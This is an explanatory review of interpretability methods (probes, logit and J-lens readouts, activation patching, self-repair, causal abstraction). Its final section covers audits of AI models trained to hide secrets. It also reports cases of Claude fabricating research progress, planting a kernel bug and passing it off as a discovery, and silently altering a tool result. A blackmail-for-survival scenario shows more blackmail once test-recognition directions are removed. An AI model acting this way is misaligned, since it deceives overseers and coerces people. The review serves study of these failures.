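Similar problems arise with truth probes in larger models. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B while the prompt instructed the model to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They ranked the features first by how closely each aligns with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

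Deleting features near the top of both rankings reversed the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on the number deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed the answer on 6 percent, and deleting random features reversed it on 1 percent. Deleting the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own score, changing it by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features.

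Part of the first gap results from how the features were selected, because the shared features had to rank highly for their effect on the output. The gap also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then scored 12.2 percent and the probe-only features 8.5 percent, while random features stayed at 1 percent, so the probe-only features have some influence too. The probe seems to combine features that affect the answer a good deal with others that affect it less, and its weights alone are not enough to tell them apart.

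*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports a sharper failure in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. The researchers wrote 25 facts and presented a false version of each in five ways. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for only one to four.

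A linear probe trained on 640 other prompts distinguished truth from falsehood with 77 percent accuracy at layer 10, but deleting the probe's direction while the model wrote its answer never restored the correct fact. In 25 cases, the model had repeated the falsehood although the true word still ranked highly in the readout. Deleting the J-lens direction for the false word in layers 19 to 29 restored the correct fact in 11 of these cases. Deleting a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction did not restore it in any of them. Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe detects a representation that does not control what the model writes.

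However, the two deletions test different things. Removing the false word's direction makes that word less likely by construction, which gives the correct one a better chance. Removing a signal for truth gives no comparable reason to expect the correct answer. If the model used such a signal to reject falsehoods, removing it should make the model accept more of them, which could be tested on the prompts it originally got right. Another fair test would be to strengthen the signal on the prompts it got wrong. One would expect a recovery rate of zero whether the model uses the probe's direction or ignores it.

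The result for the lens direction is better supported because of its controls. It shows that the false word's direction helps keep the falsehood in the answer, but not that the model has a separate belief about the truth that takes over once the false word is gone. The correct word may simply have been the next most likely.

### Line widths without numbers

A model can also use information that a lens does not show, and Claude provides a clear example. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages broken into lines of similar length and asked it to continue them. Claude broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of line length. Yet no numbers appeared among the J-lens's top readouts anywhere in the prompt.

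The numbers appeared when the question required them. On one passage, the model gave a line's length as 46, and number words or digits appeared at 20 positions. When asked for only the first letter of that number, it answered F, and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote one. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position. The stated length became 65 and the letter became S, but the line wrapping did not change. Results on eleven passages followed the same pattern.

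The swap did not affect wrapping, but this adds little evidence because there was almost nothing to swap in this condition. The evidence that the model uses the width comes from its behaviour. The lens finds little trace of the width partly because it can only detect numbers as words, and partly because the model apparently represents the width as a number word only when a task calls for one.

Tense and parts of speech gave similar results. When asked to continue a passage set in the past, the model chose a word in the right tense, but *past* never appeared in the readouts. When the same passage followed a question about when the events took place, *past* did appear as the model read the passage. A label's absence from a readout is therefore poor evidence that the model does not represent or use the property. Asking about the property can make its label appear, but the result describes how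 the model handles that question and may not apply to ordinary use.

### Function vectors

A model given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:" will usually continue with *Rome*, although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. A function vector is an attempt to capture this kind of implied instruction. To make one, researchers average the residual stream at the last token over prompts with worked examples and subtract the average over prompts without them. They then add the difference, often scaled, to the model's state on a new prompt without examples.

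*Steerable but Not Decodable* tests function vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals or capitals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 72 combinations, the study compares how often the vector produces the right answer with how often the logit lens finds that answer without it. It counts either method as successful above 10 percent. The original expectation was that the lens would often find answers that steering could not produce, but the reverse was more common:

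| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit lens finds the answer** | 58 | 3 |
| **Logit lens does not find it** | 10 | 1 |

The gap was largest for naming the first letter of a word with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering scored 96 percent and the lens 4.7 percent. For capitals in the base version, steering scored 88 percent and the lens 5.6 percent. The lens scored higher than steering in some of the paper's detailed results, although the paper claims that steering does at least as well in every combination. For translation into Spanish in the base version of Mistral 7B, for example, the lens scored 100 percent and steering 92 percent.

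These percentages are hard to compare because the steering score comes from runs with the vector added, and the lens score comes from runs of the same model without it. Without the vector or any examples, the Llama base model named the right capital only 8 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent with five examples. An accurate lens should give a low reading when the model is not going to produce the capital.

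The study also applies the lens after steering, which is a fairer test. For capitals in the Llama base model, the lens still showed the answer at most 7.8 percent of the time. This is puzzling because the logit lens gives the model's own output at the last layer. If the measurement included that layer, the answer was rarely among the ten most likely next tokens even though steering worked.

The scoring rules may explain the difference. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first five tokens the model writes, while the lens reading counts as a success only if it gives the answer's first token at the next position. A model that wrote a line break or "the city of" before *Paris* would pass the steering test and fail the lens test. For first letters, steering succeeds if the letter appears anywhere in up to three tokens, so a model could pass by repeating the original word.

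The comparison also depends on the prompt wording. The 88 percent comes from the best of eight wordings, and the average over all eight was 66.5 percent. The lens has an advantage too, because it gets ten guesses at each layer.

The study also tried a form of tuned lens to check whether the lens was reading the wrong coordinates. This version brought only one of 14 cases above the 10 percent threshold, though the main count gives 10 such cases and the paper does not explain the difference. It can stretch or shift each entry of the state separately but cannot combine entries, so it could not undo even a simple rotation. It also learned to reproduce the final state instead of the model's output distribution. The check therefore rules out differences in scale and offset but leaves most other differences between layers untested.

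In five of the ten cases, the answer was in the model's state but the logit lens failed to read it. A small neural network, which is a more flexible reader, found it. On first letters in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the network placed the right letter in its top ten 91 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the logit lens. When trained on shuffled answers, the same network reached 35 percent, so most of its success with the real answers came from the model's state.

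In three of the remaining five cases, the task was to name an object's colour. The data contain only about eight colours, so a reader with ten guesses can list them all without looking at the state, which is why the shuffled version scored at least as well as the real one. The test could detect almost nothing, so these cases are better described as untested than as invisible to every reader. The other two cases are first letters in the Llama base model and synonyms in the chat version of Mistral.

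The study also applies the unembedding matrix to the function vectors and finds mostly fragments such as *deo* and *aber*, even for vectors that steer very well. It concludes that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. This fits how researchers build them, since a vector averaged over many countries could hardly contain the capital of each one. It would be more natural to look for words such as *capital* or *opposite*, but the study's score counts only correct answers to the task.

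Even a perfect comparison would show only that adding a vector can produce the behaviour, not that the model relies on the vector's direction when it follows ordinary examples. To test that, one would remove the direction from the model's activations on prompts with examples and see whether the model stops performing the task.

### The final answer and the next word

When a model reasons in writing before answering, researchers sometimes train a probe to predict its final answer and treat the point where the probe succeeds as the moment of decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether such a probe might only be detecting the next word. A model that considers several candidate answers writes their names, and just before each name its internal state must contain the information needed to write that name.

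They used puzzles with several candidates and included only those the model went on to solve. They looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet mentioned the right one. At that position, they trained the same kind of probe separately to predict the candidate about to appear and the candidate the model would finally choose.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next candidate 96.6 percent of the time and the final answer 22.1 percent of the time, compared with about 23 and 19 percent for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The final answer became readable mainly just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18 percent at sixteen tokens before the answer, 39 percent at four tokens before and 86 percent at one token before, then fell to 39 percent at two tokens after.

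When Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the model's states, the probe detected it at a tenth of full strength, so complete insensitivity is unlikely to explain why the probe read the final answer only weakly. The model could still have held the answer in a form unlike the artificial signal, or it may not have had an answer yet. Llama scored no better than chance on these puzzles when it had to answer at once, which suggests that it works out the answer while writing.

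The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered 467 multiple-choice questions in its thinking mode, with the final answer much easier to read than the next candidate. The reason is unclear because this test used a different task, different positions and a probe that could see all the preceding text. The researchers tried to run a matched comparison on the original puzzles, but the probe for the next candidate did not train reliably.

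Han and colleagues also tried steering to find out whether the decoded signals affect the model's choice. The intervention failed the checks they had set for it, so they draw no conclusion from it, and whether the model uses either signal to reach its answer remains untested. Their study does show that one must compare a probe for the final answer with a probe for the next word before interpreting the first probe's result as a decision.

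The logit lens scores tokens for the next position, so readers can also mistake a word the model is about to write for a decision. A candidate's name ranked first in a late layer's readout, just before the model writes it, is weak evidence of a decision. The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, so it could in principle show a settled answer earlier, but its readouts include upcoming words too.

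### What small models can settle

When a small model is trained on a known procedure, researchers know the correct value of every intermediate step and can check whether an edit leads to the right new answer. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) uses this advantage to study transformers that apply the same three layers repeatedly. In one task, the model starts from one item and follows a list of relations, each leading to another item, much like tracing relatives through a family tree. Training rewarded only the final answer.

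In one of the two designs, the logit lens read the correct current item from the answer position after every pass through the layers, even on lists longer than any in training. Replacing the state at that position with one from another example made the model apply the next relation to the other example's item, so the model does use the state that the lens reads. Because the procedure is known, the exact answer to expect after each replacement is also known.

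In the same model, information can also be present without being available for use. Once the model has followed a relation, the state at that relation's token changes. Liang and colleagues replaced the earlier state with this later one just before the model would follow the relation. At step 14 of a long list, accuracy fell from 93.8 to 9.4 percent. They then added a single vector, the average difference between states before and after use, which restored accuracy to 93.8 percent. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

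That vector was an average over many relations, so it could not have specified which relation to follow. The later state must still have contained the relation, and adding the vector made it usable again. A probe could therefore detect the relation in both states, although the model would follow it in only one. If large models similarly mark information as finished, some words in a readout may be left over from completed steps.

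Results from small models may also not carry over to larger ones. Blocking a single link can destroy the performance of a model with two layers and one attention head because it has few alternative routes, but the same may not happen in a model with dozens of layers and heads. Even when researchers know the task, they may not know how the model solves it. Liang and colleagues found that their models sometimes reached correct answers through shortcuts, without representing every intermediate step.

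Researchers can test large models on behaviour that people care about, such as naming an author or repeating a falsehood, but a null result is harder to interpret because the information could be in many other places in the model. The Spanish experiment partly addresses this problem by showing that the same edit works on a neighbouring task, but the Minerva experiment has no such comparison for its truth probe.

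Two small models trained on the same task can work differently. In the bracket study, one training run produced a model that matched brackets in the first layer instead of the second. In a related test on subject–verb agreement, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of four models to chance. The fourth had moved some of the information in its first layer and failed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

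## When an intervention misleads

Changing an activation and observing the effect on the model's answer gives better evidence than a readout, but it can also mislead. The edit may change the answer through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text, making an unused direction look important. Or the answer may stay the same even though the model uses the direction, because later layers compensate for the loss or another copy of the information remains.

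### States the model never reaches

Patches and swaps build a new state from parts of old ones, and the result may be a state that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first number from one point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They also tested three common kinds of intervention in language models, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

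Grant and colleagues call an edit's departure from ordinary activations harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Such a pathway matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model normally finds the answer, but not necessarily to one who only wants to control the answer.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how it can mislead, using a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second hidden number plus the third, so it always equals x. The first hidden number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it were not always 0.

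The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5. The table shows what happens when we run the network on input 1 and patch in parts of the hidden state from input 5.

| Patched part | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

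The last patch makes the network behave as if its input were 5, although the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The first number differs between the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction adds half of that difference to the second number, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop just before the receiver. For example, the right way to complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" is *Mary*. They looked for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by gradient descent a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. They measured how much of the logit gap between the two names each patch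 closed. A value above 100 percent means that the preference reversed on average.

| Patched part, at layer 8 | Gap closed | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
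| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The block's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers and its output has 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. These dimensions can play the role of the first number in the small network. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream, where lens directions lie, is less prone to this problem.

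Directions obtained from derivatives can also mislead. If the small network's output is a token's logit, the J-lens direction for that token is (0, 2, 1). Patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, but four fifths of the change comes through the second number, which is always 0 in ordinary runs. A derivative measures how the output would respond to a change in that number, whether or not the change ever happens. A successful J-lens swap could therefore work partly through directions that are normally inactive in the model.

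### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also criticize the test in the third row of the GPT-2 table, which removes the part of a direction that the next matrix ignores and patches along the rest. Applied to the third number of the small network, the test reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, leaving only 20 percent of the original effect. It would therefore reject the direction that everyone agrees is correct.

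By the same calculation, the direction (1, 1, 0) keeps 40 percent of its effect, so the wrong direction scores higher on the test. Both figures depend on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 before patching gives an output of 5 in both cases. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions, because this network has only one direction left once the ignored ones are removed. GPT-2's feed-forward block can have up to 768 left, so the test can be more informative there.

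Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch reverses only 4.2 percent of answers, which in their view means it failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that GPT-2 spreads this signal over several components, so one direction that closes nearly half the gap is important even if it rarely reverses the answer alone. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

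How often this happens in trained models remained open, but the small network shows that a successful patch does not prove that a model ordinarily uses what was patched. Patching the whole activation can give a warning. In the feed-forward block, patching the learned direction closed 46.7 percent of the gap, while patching the whole activation closed none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, as when effects of +3 and −2 add up to +1.

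DAS usually trains with an objective that rewards ever larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole. So a larger effect does not make a learned direction better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison of part and whole would still miss the small network's misleading patch, because both give 5.

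### Planted pathways

Nobody knows which successful interventions on an ordinary language model work for the right reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They call an intervention pernicious, for claims about a model's natural mechanism, if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

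Each planted unit responds only when the state moves further in some direction than it does on any of the benchmark's prompts, so the units stay inactive on those prompts and don't change the model's answers. Switching the units off after an intervention shows whether the new answer depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, including some on unmodified models. The tests with planted units used two tasks, choosing *he* or *she* and making a verb agree with its subject.

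They trained DAS directions on the altered models and counted the successes in which planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. The ranges below cover three designs in which individual neurons leave their natural range:

| Model | Pronouns | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
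| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen planted these pathways, so the figures do not estimate how often interventions mislead in ordinary models. They show that a search for an effective direction will often find one that uses a shortcut, if the model has one. But the search is not the only cause. Directions trained on the original models also worked mainly through planted units in 31 to 77 percent of their successes on pronouns, when Liu and Chen applied them at 0.2 to 4 times normal strength. The study did not test lens swaps at double strength, but this result is a reason for caution about them. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an interactive page for trying such swaps, reports that smaller models are easy to push too far.

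In Liu and Chen's tests, an edited state's distance from natural states was a poor way to detect misleading successes. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random misleading success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural states never scored more than 0.62 on either task. On pronouns it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because misleading edits were typically closer to natural states than genuine ones. The small network shows how this can happen, since setting its first number to 1,000 has no effect, while raising the second from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by 1.

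The paper's own detector forces each feed-forward neuron later in the model back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the three designs in the table, partly because forcing a planted unit back to zero is almost the same as switching it off. On a fourth design, where every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also corrects unusual combinations did better in most cases but scored 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen.

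On unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard patches and DAS depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring about only one kind of pathway, because the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of misleading successes in the fourth design. In one exception, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in unmodified Qwen, and 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. Because the model had no planted units, they could not confirm that these successes were misleading.

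### Compensation by later layers

An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer's output and found that another layer partly compensated. This compensation, called self-repair, suggests that ablation can make an important component look dispensable.

Later work disagrees about the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that much of what looks like a response to damage is opposition that existed before the ablation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the correct answer's logit, and a later neuron always subtracts three tenths of whatever that component adds, leaving a net contribution of 7. Ablating the component removes both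 effects, so the logit falls by 7 instead of 10. The difference of 3 looks like repair even though no new mechanism has activated.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the strength of a signal while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the effects at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of each direction's range. This fits constant opposition better than a backup that switches on at a threshold. The team chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so these fractions may not hold for other directions or tasks.

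Layers can also partly cancel each other's contributions in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. An edit at one layer may therefore weaken before it reaches the layers that would use it, which is another reason to repeat a swap across several layers.

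### Two copies that each suffice

No compensation is necessary if the model already stores the information twice. Suppose a state has two numbers, p and q, both equal to 1 if a planet is Mars and 0 otherwise. The model answers *red* if p + q is greater than 0.5.

| State | How it arises | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | ordinary prompt about Mars | red |
| (0, 1) | p removed | red |
| (1, 0) | q removed | red |
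| (0, 0) | both removed | not red |

Removing either copy alone changes nothing, which would suggest that the model uses neither. But if we start from a prompt about another planet, with state (0, 0), setting either number to 1 produces *red*. In the earlier (a, 0, b) network, changing a has no effect in either direction. Inserting a concept where it is absent can therefore distinguish a copy that the model can use from one that it ignores, which removal alone can't do.

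Removing copies together also works, but the number of combinations grows quickly, with 45 pairs and 120 triples for ten candidate directions. The copies may also serve different tasks. *J-Space* interprets the experiment with the *Spanish* direction as evidence of two routes for the same fact, one for continuing the text and one for answering questions about it.

A lens may also capture only part of one copy of a concept. Suppose the model stores the concept as the state (6, 8) and measures it along (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. If the lens direction is (1, 0), removing it leaves (0, 8), and the model's measurement falls to 6.4. A later layer with a threshold of 5 will behave as before. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda makes the related point that the space J-lens directions describe is meant to approximate the one the model works in, but is not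 identical to it.

### Causal abstraction

One successful edit is consistent with many explanations. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which a researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might follow and assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the model's state. The researcher then checks, for each variable, whether the algorithm predicts the results of many interchange interventions, which are activation patches that carry the variable's value from one run (the source) into another (the base).

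For example, the algorithm for the base problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 might first compute a sum, S, then double it and add 7. If the source problem is (5 + 6) × 3 + 1, its S is 11, and patching that value into the base should give 11 × 2 + 7 = 29. If the patched part carried the source's final answer instead, the result would be 34, and if it carried nothing relevant, the result would stay at 49. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches that give the predicted answer.

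On the task with Mary and John, Wu and colleagues reached 70 percent with a direction in GPT-2's residual stream and 4 percent with one in the feed-forward block. By this standard, the swaps on two-hop questions in Claude (54 to 70 percent successful) partly support the proposed intermediate step, but they don't show that the lens direction always functions as that step.

Even perfect accuracy covers only the interventions a researcher has tried. Joshi and colleagues point out that several explanations may fit such evidence equally well. An algorithm may also fit because the researcher was free to choose how its variables correspond to the model's state. DAS usually allows only linear correspondences, such as rotations. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. Such a map could in effect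 compute S from the inputs itself, even if the network never does.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes this harder, but assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. In the modular-division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, a linear probe mostly missed information that the model was using. Linear maps can also compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues, quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz, observed that these maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy. Fitting the same kind of map to a deliberately wrong algorithm would be a useful check, similar to control tasks for probes. Lens swaps are less prone to this problem because the lens fixes the directions beforehand, although researchers still choose the layers, positions and strength.

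### Controls for a lens intervention

A convincing study would combine several controls, each of which removes a different rival explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Make changes of equal size in random directions | Any disturbance that large would change the answer |
| Check that the output stays coherent | The edit has damaged the model |
| Predict a specific new answer beforehand | The edit only weakens the old answer |
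| Compare when edits to the concept and to the answer take effect | The concept's direction already contains the answer |
| Stop the edited concept from returning along the lens directions | The rest of the state matters only because later layers copy the concept from it |
| Choose all settings on some prompts and test on others | The edit works only on the prompts used to find it |

Gurnee and colleagues used the timing and re-entry controls in their swaps on Claude.

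A control ablation should change the state by as much as the ablation being tested, and removing the same number of directions does not guarantee this. A state of length 100 with 4,096 numbers typically has a component of only about 1.6 along a random direction, so removing that component is a much smaller edit than removing 10 units of a concept. The random features that Tiwari and colleagues deleted from Gemma matched the tested features in number, but deleting them barely changed the model's output probabilities, possibly because most of them were inactive. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses stricter random controls for a vision model. They keep the size and position of each ablation and remove only its relation to what the block computed.

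Coherence checks also vary in strictness. Tiwari and colleagues counted an output as coherent if it was still "True" or "False", and every output passed. A model that always answered "False" would pass too. In one of their tests, 86 of the 90 reversed answers went from "True" to "False". The intervention may have removed evidence for truth, or it may have pushed the model towards "False" whatever the prompt. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by predicting a different answer for each prompt, as when replacing *spider* with *ant* changes the answer from 8 to 6. If an intervention fails its checks, as Han and colleagues' attempt to steer written reasoning did, we can't infer what the model uses from whether its answer changes.

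Testing on held-out prompts matters most when the direction was found through training or repeated trials. The prompts should vary in both wording and concepts, since a direction that works on new sentences about Mars may still fail on other planets. Held-out tests do not rule out a hidden pathway that works on every prompt. Liu and Chen evaluated their interventions on held-out pairs, but planted pathways still produced most of the successes on pronouns.

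## Readouts in audits of AI models

In most lens experiments, researchers know which word to look for. An auditor is looking for knowledge or aims that a model does not reveal, and may not know what they are. Researchers therefore often test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to hide something.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game modelled on Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret noun, such as *smile*, without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The noun appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

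The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, where the secret word often had a high probability, especially at unremarkable tokens such as commas and *the*. They averaged each token's probability over a whole response, discarded the tokens that the model had actually written, and took the highest-scoring ones as guesses. Each method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once | Successful attempts |
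|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions written by another AI model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per response | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per response | 75% | 35% |
| Another AI model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

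The lens did much better than questioning the model. The 75 percent figure allows up to 50 guesses per model, so 35 percent is the fairer figure to compare with the other methods. The hints alone were enough to identify the word for 19 of the 20 models. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model that is hiding an objective. That is reasonable, but this experiment still does not show the lens revealing something that ordinary observation would miss.

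In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added two secrets that are harder to guess. One model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The other follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but won't reveal their content. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, saw one exchange with or without the readout.

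On ordinary prompts, logit-lens readouts raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Readouts from the models before their secret training didn't help or misled the auditor, except that the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. The useful words therefore probably came from the secret training and not just from the prompt.

The lens helped less when the prompt asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret is often missing from the activations during a refusal. An auditor would do better to apply the lens while the model is doing a task that depends on the secret. Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" requires no access to activations, and it revealed the gender or the coded instruction more than 90 percent of the time.

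In an earlier draft, white-box methods (those that read activations) worked unrealistically well on the guessing game. The training data consisted almost entirely of conversations about the secret, which biased the model's activations towards it. The final version mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The same problem could affect any audit of a specially trained model.

Neither paper reports removing the secret word's lens direction to see whether the hints change. The models must use their secrets somehow, but these results show only that the lens can decode them.

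### Unspoken assessments in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from safety audits of Claude. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored the results and reported made-up progress. While Claude was reading the results, the J-lens showed *fake*, *injection* and *fraud*, which suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model.

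In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda admits that this explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading of the transcript, which makes the case a good example of a readout suggesting a hypothesis.

In another transcript, after failing to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed *panic* at the comma where Claude changed its plan and *fake* at the verb *add*, before Claude had written anything about deception.

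A third case shows how easily such words can be misread. The J-lens showed *hiding* as Claude called a tool, and Claude then silently replaced the tool's wrong answer with the correct one. *Hiding* appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it could not refer to the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

These are selected examples, and nobody changed the activations to test them. To judge how suspicious *fake* or *hiding* should make an auditor, we would also need to know how often those words appear in harmless transcripts.

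### Removing *fake* and *fictional*

Gurnee and colleagues intervened in one audit scenario. In the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. Before Claude wrote anything, the J-lens showed *leverage* at the emails about the affair and *survival* at the news of the shutdown. It also showed *fake* and *fictional* early in the prompt.

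The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens of this second kind, including *scenario* and *simulation*, at every position across the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal:

| | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

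They conclude that Claude behaved well partly because it recognized the test. In most of the edited runs, Claude still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

Nanda is more cautious about the cause. Removing the direction for *fake* makes the model less likely to write *fake*, so some of the fall from 71 to 3 percent follows directly from the edit. Claude also reasons in writing before it acts, so not writing that the situation is a test may itself change what it does. The edit might therefore affect behaviour mainly by suppressing certain words.

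The unedited runs provide some evidence against this explanation. Claude did not mention a test in about 52 of them, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of those. If leaving the test unmentioned were all that mattered, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. Nanda also expects some real effect because of these runs. However, the runs may have differed in other ways. For example, Claude may have rejected blackmail so quickly that it had no reason to discuss whether the situation was real. Blocking the 28 tokens in the output while leaving the activations alone would be a more direct test. Removing equally large unrelated components would help rule out general damage to the model.

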